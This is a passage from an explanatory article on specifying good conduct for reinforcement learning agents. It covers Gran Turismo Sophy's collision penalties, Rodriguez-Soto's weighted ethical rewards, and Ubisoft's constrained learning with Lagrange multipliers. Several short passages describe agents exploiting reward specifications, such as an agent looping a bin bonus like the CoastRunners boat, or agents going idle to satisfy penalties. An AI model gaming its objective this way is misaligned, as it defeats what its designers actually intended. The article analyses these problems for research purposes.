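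The final penalties still reflect crude judgements of fault. Sophy receives the unsporting-collision penalty even if an opponent turns into it mid-curve, and the rear-end penalty even if it hits a car ahead that braked for no reason. These mistakes encourage caution, whereas mistakes in the earlier rules had let agents commit fouls without penalty. The team added the unsporting-collision penalty at Sarthe because raising the any-collision penalty there had made the agent very timid.

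Stewards advised on the hand-written rules and assessed some of the trained agents. Their judgements never entered the reward directly and influenced training only through changes the engineers made afterwards.

### Why the same reward can produce different manners

The final reward again penalised contact that was not Sophy's fault, yet the new agents were less timid than those in the first tests. Sony AI attributes this to better driving and better training opponents. With the invented numbers, if a better driver touches the other car in only one careful attempt out of fifty, the attempt is worth 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 6, even with the 200-point penalty for any contact, so an agent that used to stay behind would now try to pass.

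Part of the improvement in skill came from how the agent perceived other cars. The team first tried virtual rays that measured the distance to the nearest opponent in each direction. A car could disappear between two rays, and the distances did not directly show whether it was speeding up or slowing down. A grid around the agent also supplied speeds, but each cell could hold only one car, and the agent's decisions could change abruptly when an opponent crossed from one cell to the next. The final version used two lists, one of cars ahead and one of cars behind, giving each car's position, velocity and acceleration. A stronger collision penalty can't make up for missing this information, because an agent that can't detect that the car ahead is braking may hit it anyway.

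Many game-playing agents improve by playing against copies of themselves, but this prepared Sophy badly for racing against people. A human driver may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. An agent trained only against its own copies hasn't learned to allow for this, so it runs into the back of the car and is penalized. In chess, by contrast, a player is never penalized for an opponent's poor move.

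The team therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of the game's built-in drivers and hand-picked, well-behaved agents from earlier experiments. To test this choice, it trained five agents with each of three groups of opponents. Four copies of each agent then ran ten seven-lap races at Sarthe against four copies of the Sophy that competed in October 2021. The team measured each side's points and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might earn a penalty.

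Agents trained with the mixed group did best on both measures. Those trained only against the built-in drivers, which behave too much alike, had middling scores and caused many collisions. Those trained against accident-prone agents learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept their distance and were not very competitive. Sony AI calls this "learned helplessness". All three groups had the same reward, so a designer could not have predicted from the reward alone which agents would cause many collisions and which would keep their distance.

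Sophy also needed practice in situations that rarely arise by chance. To use another car's slipstream, the pocket of reduced air resistance behind it, Sophy must be close behind that car on a long straight, which may happen only a few times in a race, or not at all. If the car ahead always keeps to the right, Sophy learns to pass only on the left. With advice from a retired competitive Gran Turismo driver, the team identified the critical situations on each track and built training scenarios around them. At Sarthe, these included starts with eight cars, slipstream passes and the final chicane in light traffic. Simple controllers kept some opponents on chosen lines. Other scenarios placed Sophy on the full track with zero, one, two, three or seven cars nearby, and varied their positions, starting speeds and driving styles.

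An agent can lose a skill if its recent training data contain too few examples of it. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* explains that the team stored data from different scenarios in separate tables and drew a fixed share of every training batch from each. The team also recorded the moments just before Sophy lost control in test races at Sarthe and used them as starting points for further practice.

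### Removing the collision penalties

Wurman and colleagues used the same kind of four-against-four race to test the penalties. They trained one set of agents without the any-collision penalty and another with no collision penalties. The agents became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed penalties. Test drivers and stewards judged both versions much too unsporting.

This is the most direct evidence that the penalties changed Sophy's behaviour. It also supports keeping the any-collision penalty, since the more selective penalties were not enough on their own. But the test measured Sophy's conduct against copies of itself, not people, and the automatic count of questionable collisions only approximates a steward's judgement.

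The number of training runs was also small. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee asked for 8 to 16 runs for each setting in the paper's comparisons. The team increased the number from three to five and conceded that this gave less statistical confidence than everyone would like. Each run used a PlayStation, a computer and a graphics processor for more than ten days.

The same referee thought the long discussion of etiquette could be cut, since it seemed to mean only that certain collisions were not allowed. The team replied that this was not strictly true, because the collisions people tolerate depend on context and nobody has defined them precisely. It had used rough measures of sportsmanship and skilled drivers' impressions, but acknowledged that the criteria remained subjective.

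### Choosing which agent to race

Sophy's behaviour continued to fluctuate after its overall performance levelled off. One saved policy might be slightly better at slipstream passes and slightly worse in a chicane. The team saved thousands of policies and kept those with the best trade-offs between lap time, collisions and time off the course. The team then tested their racing skills, and a committee reviewed the results and videos to find the most competitive and best-behaved candidates. These candidates raced against one another and then against Polyphony's test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice.

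Sophy's good behaviour in public came partly from people rejecting versions that behaved badly. One referee objected that the project had relied on human expertise almost everywhere, including the reward, the opponents and the selection of the final policy. The team replied that human judgement was necessary because the goal included a vague idea of sportsmanship, and that systems which work closely with people will need such involvement. That answer is reasonable for a racing game, but relying on human judgement makes the method expensive to copy, because a studio would need expert judges as well as a reward function.

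The start at Sarthe took further work. Eight copies of Sophy could get through the first chicane fairly smoothly from a standing start, but starts with human drivers were always chaotic. The team tried many variations of the reward to find one that made Sophy acceptable to test drivers but did not make it give up too many places. For the October race, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest.

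### The races of July and October 2021

Four copies of Sophy raced against four of the best Japanese Gran Turismo drivers on 2 July and again on 21 October 2021. Each event had one race on each of the three tracks. The eight cars earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in finishing order, with double points at Sarthe. The human team won 86 to 70 in July, and Sophy won 104 to 52 in October.

According to Sony AI, Sophy's cars received two collision infractions and one warning in July, while the human drivers received one infraction. The emergency changes had evidently kept the agents from being disqualified, but the team later found that the agents had become too timid around other cars. At Sarthe, Sophy once slowed down and moved over to let a human driver pass. It was also poor at starts and could not use its speed to catch a car 50 to 70 metres ahead.

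Before October, the team adjusted the training scenarios to address these weaknesses, enlarged the neural network, improved the group of training opponents, and made small changes to the reward and to the information Sophy received. Because the team made all these changes together, no one can tell from the better result how much the changes to the reward contributed.

In October, Sophy's cars received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe alone, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings there. Both teams also received smaller penalties for leaving the course. One of the Sophy cars started at the front, collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the course and dropped to last place, but recovered to win. These numbers are too small to show that Sophy committed fewer fouls or which side drove more fairly, though they are consistent with Sophy having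 become much more competitive without becoming overly aggressive.

Sophy's speed makes its sportsmanship harder to judge. J. Christian Gerdes, a referee who works on full-scale automated race cars, noted after the July races that Sophy was much faster than the human drivers on two of the tracks, so once it was in front it stayed there. A car that is far ahead has few chances to foul anyone. A version about as fast as its opponents would allow a fairer test. Gerdes suggested using such a version, but to find out how well Sophy could pass.

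The published evidence allows only a limited independent check. Nature's referees reviewed the method and received the full videos of the October races, and Sony later published race videos. The human drivers were real competitors, and the stewards' penalties are a measure of conduct separate from the reward. However, the internal test drivers worked for Polyphony, a partner in the project. The team published pseudocode but not its full program. The commercial game lacks the interface needed to train an agent, although Polyphony has given access to a few universities and research facilities.

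### The released game and later research

Sony AI and Polyphony released Sophy in Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023 as an opponent on four circuits. It became a permanent part of the game that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025, and version 3.0 came out in a paid expansion in December 2025. In its 2026 retrospective, Sony AI claims it trained the released agent to be more sporting and quotes Wurman as saying Sophy is the first real AI that deserves to be called "a good sport". The retrospective gives no collision counts or stewards' verdicts from the released versions to support either claim.

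The goal also changed when Sophy became a product, because its developers now had to make races enjoyable for beginners as well as experts. The right amount of aggression therefore depended on the player. In GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption*, Patrick MacAlpine of Sony AI says the team had updated the reward functions so that it could control aggression and overtaking, but he does not give the formulas.

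*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), by Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, most of whom work at Sony AI, describes the later reward in more detail. The standard Sophy agent still receives a fixed penalty for any collision. It also receives a complex penalty based on an estimate of fault. If Sophy is judged to be at fault, this penalty grows with the square of the difference in velocity. The team has thus returned to modelling blame, but has kept the simple penalty that closed the earlier loopholes.

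Ma and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the experts who design such rewards. They asked the system in one sentence for an agent that wins races while obeying the usual rules and showing good sportsmanship. A language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model compared the agents using video and driving data and chose the best. One of the researchers commented on that agent's driving, and the first model revised the agent's reward function. The system repeated this cycle four times.

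Ma and colleagues measured unsporting driving by the time an agent spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the course. They set the limits at the highest values among five standard Sophy agents and counted any agent that exceeded them as finishing last. All ten runs of the full system produced an agent within the limits, and three of these agents placed better on average than Sophy. When a language model's comments replaced a person's, only three of ten runs stayed within the limits, so a little human feedback still seems to make a large difference to how agents behave.

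Meeting these limits shows only that an agent touches other cars no more than Sophy does. Contact time doesn't show who caused a collision, and an agent can block unfairly without touching anyone. The opponents were the game's built-in drivers, so the results also don't show how the agents would treat human opponents.

Ma and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents against the same one-sentence goal. Two people agreed on the better agent 78.5 percent of the time, and the model agreed with people almost as often, 74.1 percent of the time. The question covered winning as well as sportsmanship, so these figures don't measure agreement about fouls alone. They do suggest that the labels for a fault classifier would have been inconsistent even if Sony AI had collected enough of them.

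Almost all the rewards the language model wrote contained suitable components, and many of the differences between them were in the weights. Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights in two of the system's weaker rewards until those rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best agent's, then trained new agents with them. One of the adjusted rewards produced an agent that finished in better positions than before but collided more.

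## Calculating how much an ethical reward must weigh

Sony AI's team adjusted Sophy's penalties by hand until test drivers and stewards accepted the result. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) replaces this trial and error with a calculation, at least for a small game whose rules the designer knows completely.

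The method has two steps. In the first, reward specification, the designer turns a moral value such as civility into an ethical reward. In the second, ethical embedding, the designer multiplies that reward by a weight and adds it to the agent's ordinary reward. The weight has to be large enough that ethical behaviour earns the agent more total reward than any other behaviour.

The designer changes only the rewards and leaves the learning algorithm alone, for reasons given in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023), a Barcelona doctoral thesis on the method. An agent could instead learn from both rewards separately, but this requires a more complex algorithm. The designer would also have to control how the agent learns and make sure it takes the ethical reward into account, which may be impossible if someone else built the agent.

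### Turning a moral value into a reward

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define a moral value as a set of norms plus an evaluation function E, which scores an action from −1, if it strongly goes against the value, to 1, if it strongly promotes it. The evaluation function is needed because a list of norms can't distinguish actions that are good but not obligatory, such as acts of charity, from actions that are merely allowed.

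The ethical reward for taking action a in state s has a part for each:

R_N(s, a) = −(number of norms the agent breaks by taking a in s)

R_E(s, a) = max(0, E(a))

R_v(s, a) = R_N(s, a) + R_E(s, a)

An agent breaks a norm by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory when it could. The evaluation function can only add a bonus, so an action that is bad but permitted earns 0. Suppose the guard from the behaviour-tree example must not strike prisoners, but no norm covers insults. The guard loses 1 point for a strike but nothing for an insult, even if the designer has rated insults at −0.9. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this rule so that the reward would not restrict the agent more than the norms do.

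### Combining the two rewards

In a multi-objective Markov decision process, the agent receives a separate reward for each goal after every action. Here the rewards are the game's own reward R₀ and the ethical reward R_v, so every policy has an expected return for each.

A policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns the largest total bonus any policy can. An ethical policy is "ethical-optimal" if no other ethical policy has a higher return in the game. Ethics therefore has strict priority, and the game's reward only matters for choosing between policies that are equally ethical.

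Q-learning needs a single reward, so the designer combines the two with a weight w:

R = R₀ + w R_v

Suppose policy A earns 10 points in the game and −2 in ethical reward, while policy B earns 7 and 0. If the ethical reward is multiplied by a weight w and added to the game score, A totals 10 − 2w and B totals 7, so B scores higher when w exceeds 1.5. This threshold is the 3 game points the agent gives up by choosing B, divided by the 2 points of ethical reward it gains.

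Now add policy C, which earns 8 in the game and −1.5 in ethical reward. It looks like a compromise, but no weight makes it the best choice:

| Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 7 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

On a graph of game return against ethical return, C lies inside the straight line joining A and B. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use "convex hull" to mean the set of policies that are best for at least one combination of positive weights. This set contains A and B but not C, so a designer looking for the right weight can ignore C.

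An existing algorithm, Convex Hull Value Iteration, computes the hull from the game's rules. The designer then compares the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical returns. The threshold is the weight at which their combined scores are equal. The other policies don't need to be checked because, as the weight rises, the best policy moves along the hull one neighbour at a time, so the policy with the second-highest ethical return is the last to be best before the most ethical one.

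### Why a large enough weight exists

The paper's main theorem applies to any game with finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy. For every such game, some weight on the ethical reward makes all optimal policies ethical-optimal.

The proof compares the ethical-optimal policy with an unethical one that earns more in the game. When the ethical weight is near zero, the unethical policy has the higher combined score. As the weight increases, the ethical policy's score gains on the unethical one's linearly and eventually overtakes it. The weight at which this happens differs between unethical policies, and the designer needs a weight above the highest of these thresholds. A finite game always has a highest threshold, but there might not be one with infinitely many policies, because an agent could break a norm with ever smaller probability and still keep most of the gain.

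The requirement that an ethical policy exists is a version of the philosophical principle "ought implies can", and the method fails without it. Suppose an agent can put two pieces of garbage in a bin only by knocking someone over. It earns 2 for the garbage and loses 1 for knocking the person over, a total of 1, while an agent that does neither gets 0. Raising the weight on the ethical reward widens this gap, which gives the agent more reason to knock the person over. The theorem doesn't apply to this game because no policy both avoids violations and earns the largest bonus.

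Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that the norms don't contradict one another. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they argue that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. The assumption may be acceptable if it excludes only rare, tragic dilemmas, but ordinary game rules can also conflict, as the later section on conflicting norms in Pac-Man shows.

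### The public civility game

The team's test is a single-learner version of the public civility game, which three team members introduced in 2020 with two learning agents. Two agents walk along a narrow path to their destinations, and garbage blocks the agent on the left. That agent can throw the garbage aside at once, which may hit the other agent, wait until the other agent is out of the way, or carry the garbage to a bin, which takes longer.

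Only the left agent learns. The right agent follows a script and usually walks forward, but has a 50 percent chance of standing still at the start. The learner receives 20 points at its destination and loses 1 for every step before that. The value of civility has one norm, which prohibits hitting the other agent with the garbage, so a hit earns −1 in ethical reward, while using the bin earns 1.

The convex hull contains three policies:

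| Policy | Game return | Ethical return | Weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage aside regardless of the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent but doesn't always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The ethical policy beats the regimented one when 0.59 + 0.24w is greater than 1.43 + 0.12w, so w must exceed 0.84 ÷ 0.12, or 7. A designer who only wanted to prevent hits could set w just above 5.2. The additional weight is needed to make the agent do more than the norm demands.

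A one-move delay would explain the figure of 7. The returns in the table fit an agent that arrives one move later when it uses the bin than when it follows the norm without using the bin. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.7, instead of 20 points now, the agent gets −1 now and 20 points a move later, worth −1 + 0.7 × 20 = 13. The weighted bonus has to make up for the 7 points it loses. As with the villager and the coin, a more valuable destination would need a larger weight, but here the designer can calculate the new weight without running more experiments.

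Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1 and trained the agent by Q-learning for 5,000 iterations. It learned to take the garbage to the bin, and its returns settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The passage on training gives the weight as 0.71 and the final ethical return as 2.4, but the decimal points must be misplaced, since the unethical policy would be the best of the three with a weight of 0.71.

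Rodríguez Soto's thesis adds a test closer to a commercial use, in which a conversational agent questions someone about a video game while they play it. The moral value is respect, and in the ethical environment the agent learned to collect answers without disturbing the player's engagement. The player was simulated, so the result doesn't show whether real players would find the agent respectful.

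### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to the ethical reward as the designer wrote it, so no weight can make up for a norm the designer left out. The bonus can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a game lets the agent take garbage out of the bin and put it back in for another point. An ethical policy must, by definition, earn the largest possible total of bonuses, so the agent would have to keep emptying and refilling the bin, much as the CoastRunners boat kept circling its lagoon. The calculation would then give the weight that makes this behaviour optimal.

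Computing the hull also requires a complete model of the game, including the probability of every outcome. The civility game is small enough for this, but most commercial games have too many states.

The agent must also find the optimal policy. Tabular Q-learning does so if it trains for long enough and keeps trying all the actions. Rodríguez Soto limits the thesis to tabular methods because no deep reinforcement learning algorithm is formally guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. This limit excludes the kind of neural network that controlled Sophy.

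Choosing the smallest sufficient weight makes this condition harder to meet. At a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy has a combined score of 2.294 and the regimented policy 2.282, so an agent that comes within one percent of the best possible score could still leave the garbage out of the bin in some games. At a weight of 20, the scores are 5.39 and 3.83, and the difference is much easier to learn. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prefer the smallest weight because it keeps the new environment as close as possible to the original. In a game, where rewards are only numbers, a designer has good reason to choose a larger weight. However, large penalties can also disrupt learning, as with the early Gran Turismo agent that stood still to avoid walls.

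As with any penalty, the agent can still break the norms while it learns, so the guarantee applies only to the final policy.

Whether other agents are learning also matters. The right-hand agent in the civility game follows a fixed script, so the learner faces the same game throughout. If both agents learn, each one's best policy depends on what the other currently does. Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023) describe a family of games in which they can still guarantee that several agents learn ethical behaviour together.

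### Averages and bad episodes

An expected return is an average over many games, so agents that behave very differently can have the same expected return. An agent that commits one violation in every game averages as many violations as an agent that commits none in nine games and ten in the tenth. If their average game returns are also equal, their combined returns will be equal whatever the weight of the ethical reward.

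Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this problem in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and can kill harmless animals for food. They trained some agents on a weighted sum of game reward and ethical penalty, with weights from 0.1 to 10. They trained others on an objective that scored each episode separately and gave almost no credit for game reward once the episode exceeded a set number of violations.

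Singh and colleagues plotted average return against average violations, and the methods looked the same. They then compared agents with similar average returns under a limit of one violation per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, agents with the separate judgement averaged 1.04 violations, compared with 2.20 for agents with the weighted sum.

Singh and colleagues name the work of Rodriguez-Soto's team as the closest to their own and criticise its use of a weighted sum. The criticism is weaker when the norm allows no violations, because an episode can't contain fewer than zero violations, so if the average is zero, every episode that can occur has none. Singh and colleagues also tried a fixed range of weights rather than calculating a sufficient one. Their result matters most to a designer who tolerates some violations or whose agent falls short of the optimum, and such a shortfall is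 hard to avoid in a large game.

### Several values in order of priority

Civility is a single value, and most games would need more than one. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) let the designer rank several values. These include the agent's own goal, treated as the value of "achievement", which cannot be ranked first. An ethical policy is now one that comes first in a lexicographic order, meaning that it has the best return for the top value, with lower values used only to break ties.

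Several weights no longer have a single crossing point, so the team uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of linear conditions. The weight on achievement stays at 1, and the program finds the smallest total reward that gives the ethical policy a higher score than every other policy on the hull.

In the test, a car on a small grid has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement third. The hull contains 14 policies. The policy that considers only the destination has returns of 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. The ethical policy has returns of 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety. An agent trained by Q-learning in the new environment learned the ethical policy.

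The calculated weights were 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, although safety ranks higher. A weight reflects how much the agent could gain on this map by neglecting a value, not how important the value is. The map is also an easy test of the ranking. The car can avoid every pedestrian and every bump on the same trip, so swapping safety and comfort would leave the ethical policy unchanged. In a later journal article, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report that the car's ethical behaviour does differ with the order of the values.

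The computation needed to find the hull grows exponentially with the number of values. The later section on conflicting norms in Pac-Man describes a search that replaces this calculation.

A drawback of a strict order of priority, with one value or several, is that the smallest improvement in the higher value justifies any loss in the lower one. If driving always carried a one-in-a-million risk of hitting someone, an agent that put safety first would never drive. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their definition of ethical behaviour may seem too restrictive, but defended it as a requirement for proving guarantees, comparable to the assumption in game theory that rational players always maximise their utility.

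That defence explains why the proof needs the definition, but a designer may still not want the resulting behaviour. If the norm prohibited all contact between cars, the Sophy agent that pulled over and waited for everyone to pass would be close to ethical-optimal. Polyphony's drivers wanted an opponent that raced them and touched them only occasionally. To train one, a designer has to specify how much contact is acceptable, which this method does not allow.

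## Setting limits instead of penalties in Ubisoft's navigation games

With a constraint, a designer can state how much contact between racing cars is acceptable, such as letting the agent touch another car in at most 1 percent of its moves.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to train an agent under several such limits at once. Roy and Girgis did the work as interns at Ubisoft La Forge, the game publisher's research lab. According to the paper, few finished games use learned behaviour, partly because developers have trouble controlling it. The test characters have to find their way across a map. The rules are about lava, energy and where the character looks, so they have no moral content.

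### How often a search for penalties fails

Roy and colleagues began by measuring how hard it is to find good penalties by trial and error, which is how Sony AI's team had set Sophy's. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99 percent of the time. Its reward was:

R′ = R − w₁ × (not looking) − w₂ × (in lava) − w₃ × (out of energy)

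R is the reward for reaching the goal, plus smaller rewards for getting closer. Each bracket is 1 at any step where the agent breaks the corresponding rule and 0 otherwise. The team tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

With only the marker rule, testing every weight on the grid took 7 training runs. All seven agents obeyed, and many also navigated well, because looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking. The lava rule interferes much more. When the team added it, only 2 of the 49 agents obeyed both rules and performed well, one with weights of 0.1 and 2, the other with 0.25 and 1. With all three rules, none of the 343 agents succeeded.

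Testing seven values for each weight is a crude way to search. A person would watch a few agents and adjust the weights, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search method would help. Some of the 343 agents may also have needed longer training, since each trained for only 3 million steps, while the team later trained agents with five limits for 10 million. But the 343 runs already add up to more than a billion steps, and a studio that changed one rule would have to repeat the search.

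### A penalty that adjusts itself

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a cost function and a limit added for each rule. The cost function gives a number after each action, as the reward function does, but it measures unwanted behaviour. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost stays within every limit, and the best policy is the feasible one with the highest return. For a single rule:

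maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit.

In the villager example, suppose the limit is one knocked-down villager per hundred games. The corridor returns 9 and the detour 6.56. The best policy within the limit takes the corridor at random in one game out of a hundred, for an average return of about 6.59. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no chance, but a constrained one may not. The agent also uses its whole allowance, because taking the corridor more often raises its return. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports this effect in simulated robots with a speed limit. In two of the tasks, the average constraint cost was zero early in training and then grew as the policy used the remaining allowance to earn more reward.

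To train such an agent, Roy and colleagues combine the reward and the limit in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d]

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training changes the policy to make L larger, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λC. The multiplier is therefore a penalty, but the designer doesn't choose its size. At regular intervals the program measures how often the agent has broken the rule and corrects λ, without letting it go below zero:

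λ ← max(0, λ + β [measured cost − d])

Here β sets how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations, which rises when the agent is over its budget and can fall once the agent is safely under it.

In one of the team's two environments, the program updated the multipliers after every 2,000 moves. Suppose the limit on lava is 1 percent, λ starts at 0.5 and β is 5 (these last two numbers are invented):

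| Moves in lava, out of 2,000 | Measured rate | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 21% | 5 × (0.21 − 0.01) = +1.00 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 × (0.05 − 0.01) = +0.20 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5 × (0.004 − 0.01) = −0.03 | 1.67 |

Because the limit is so low, the multiplier λ rises much faster than it can fall. An agent that never touches lava is only one percentage point under the limit, so λ drops by just 0.05 per update, and it takes 20 such updates to undo the first update in the table. If the limit were zero, λ could never fall.

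For the villager, the multiplier moves towards 2.44, the penalty at which the two routes are worth the same. If the designer doubles the value of the coin, the multiplier rises to about 4.88 automatically. This automatic adjustment is the main advantage over a fixed penalty. Finding the correct ethical weight in the civility game required a complete model of the game, whereas setting the multiplier requires only a count of violations.

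In the villager example, a simple learner pushes through in every game when λ is just below 2.44 and in none when it is just above. Over a long training run it pushes through about one time in a hundred, which is the right average, but a policy saved while λ is just below 2.44 knocks the villager down every time. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this kind of instability a broadly recognised problem, even with a single multiplier.

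### Limits that a designer can state

Researchers had used constraints and multipliers for years, mostly for safety. Roy and colleagues made three additions so that game designers could use them to specify behaviour. The simplest concerns the cost function. If a cost can be any number, nobody can tell what a sensible limit would be, and one earlier team had to train an agent without limits just to find out what costs were normal. Roy and colleagues allow only yes-or-no costs, which are 1 if the agent shows the behaviour at a given move and 0 if it doesn't. The expected total cost is then a rescaled probability:

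J_C(π) = Z × Pr(the behaviour occurs), where Z = 1 + γ + γ² + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a long game, Z is close to 10, so a rate of 1 percent corresponds to a total discounted cost of 0.1. The designer enters "1 percent" without ever seeing this total, and the program compares that rate with the average cost over recent moves, all weighted equally.

A designer can also turn a prohibition into a requirement by swapping the ones and zeros. Doing this with an ordinary reward means replacing a penalty with a bonus, which can have side effects. An agent that earns a bonus at every step may prolong the game to collect more, and an agent that loses points at every step may end the game as early as possible.

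In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) concedes that a yes-or-no test may not conveniently capture every aspect of behaviour. For example, a brush between racing cars and a heavy crash would both count as 1, although the designer could set a second, stricter limit for crashes above a certain speed. A limit on how often contact happens also doesn't help determine who caused it. Roy notes that training takes longer because the multipliers have to settle along with the policy, but finds that the designer saves more time by not having to redesign the reward. He recommends constraints as the default way to specify a task.

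Designers can also describe behaviour with numerical targets instead of limits. In *UBCL* (Cilan and Özgövde, 2025), the designer gives the agent a target from 0 to 1 for each of several traits, such as aggressiveness and cooperativeness. Training rewards the agent for moving closer to randomly chosen targets, so the designer can later change a character's style without retraining it, which the Ubisoft method doesn't offer. The agents matched their targets less accurately on cooperation than on scoring. Targets also work poorly as ethical limits, because an agent that is less aggressive than its target earns reward by becoming more aggressive.

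### Keeping a stubborn rule from wrecking training

A multiplier keeps growing as long as the agent breaks the rule. If the agent takes a long time to learn how to obey, the multiplier can become so large that each correction to the network does more harm than good. Roy and colleagues showed this by imposing an impossible rule, never touching the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replacing it with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. The multiplier kept growing, the errors of the network that estimates values exploded, and the agent's performance collapsed.

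Their second addition, normalisation, makes the rules and the task share a total weight of 1:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Training now adjusts the numbers z₁ to z_K, one for each of the K rules. The task's weight, λ₀, is the weight left over from the rules, and the number a₀ reserves a share for it. With this change, the multipliers and errors stayed bounded in the same test.

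The drawback of normalisation is that a strongly enforced rule takes weight away from the task. Suppose there is one rule and a₀ is 0. If z is 0, the rule and the task each get half the weight. If z rises to 3, the rule gets 95 percent and the task gets 5 percent. With five rules, each with a z of 3, the task gets about 1 percent.

### The agent that obeyed and did nothing else

The first test environment, called the Arena, is a small map on which the agent has to reach a green tile. The second, OpenWorld, is a much larger one. The team set these limits:

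| Behaviour | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Below the minimum energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | no rule |
| Reaching the goal | at least 99% | at least 80% |

Roy and colleagues first imposed the five Arena rules one at a time and trained five agents for each rule. Within 3 million steps, the agents learned to obey their rule and reach the tile, though the lava rule made this much harder than the rule against jumping did.

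They then imposed all five rules together and trained for 10 million steps. An agent with no limits quickly learned to reach the tile but broke every rule. An agent with the five limits obeyed all of them but completely failed to reach the tile. It had settled into trivial behavior that satisfied the rules, and almost any change would have broken one.

This agent resembles the version of Sophy that pulled over and let everyone pass, but in Sophy's case large penalties had made that the best policy it could find. Later agents showed that it was possible to obey the rules in the Arena and still reach the tile. To learn such a policy, this agent would have had to break some rules for a while during training, and the multipliers penalized it each time it tried.

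Roy and colleagues' third addition, the limit in the last row of the table, gives the agent an incentive to pursue its goal by requiring it to succeed in at least 99 percent of episodes. The limit's multiplier grows while the agent fails, just as the multiplier for lava grows while the agent stands in lava. With this success constraint, the agent learned to reach the tile and obey all five rules.

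Progress was slow at first, since an agent that rarely reaches the tile rarely gets any signal from the success constraint. The team therefore applied the same multiplier to the ordinary reward, which also pays small amounts for getting closer:

weight of the ordinary reward = max(λ₀, λ_success)

This is called a bootstrap constraint. While the agent is failing at its task, λ_success is large and keeps the rules from outweighing the task. Once the agent succeeds often enough, λ₀ becomes the dominant weight and training goes back to maximizing return within the limits. Agents trained this way improved much faster, and the method also worked with a different learning algorithm.

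OpenWorld tested the method at scale, on a map about 30,000 times the size of the agent, with mountains, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. The agent must stand still to recharge, so the energy limit conflicts directly with the task. The agent needed up to 50 million steps, but it learned to reach the goal and respect all four limits. The result shows that the complete method can handle a realistic level, but not how much each part contributed, because Roy and colleagues didn't try tuned penalties or the method without its additions on this map. They also used different settings in the two environments for how fast and how often the multipliers changed, so some tuning by hand remains.

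The success constraint needs care when the other constraints are ethical rules, because it gives the task the same standing as those rules. According to Roy and colleagues, a demanding threshold puts success first, while a lax one only gets the agent moving and then lets the other constraints take priority. Suppose a designer requires a guard to catch 99 percent of intruders and strictly limits how often it strikes prisoners. If no policy can do both, the two multipliers push the policy in opposite directions, and the method has no rule for which constraint should take priority. The civility game's method, by contrast, always put ethics first. A designer could get closer to that by setting the success threshold just high enough to keep the guard from standing idle.

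*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) sets the reward to zero and expresses a robot's whole task as constraints, so the multipliers are the only weights.

### Bystanders in Doom

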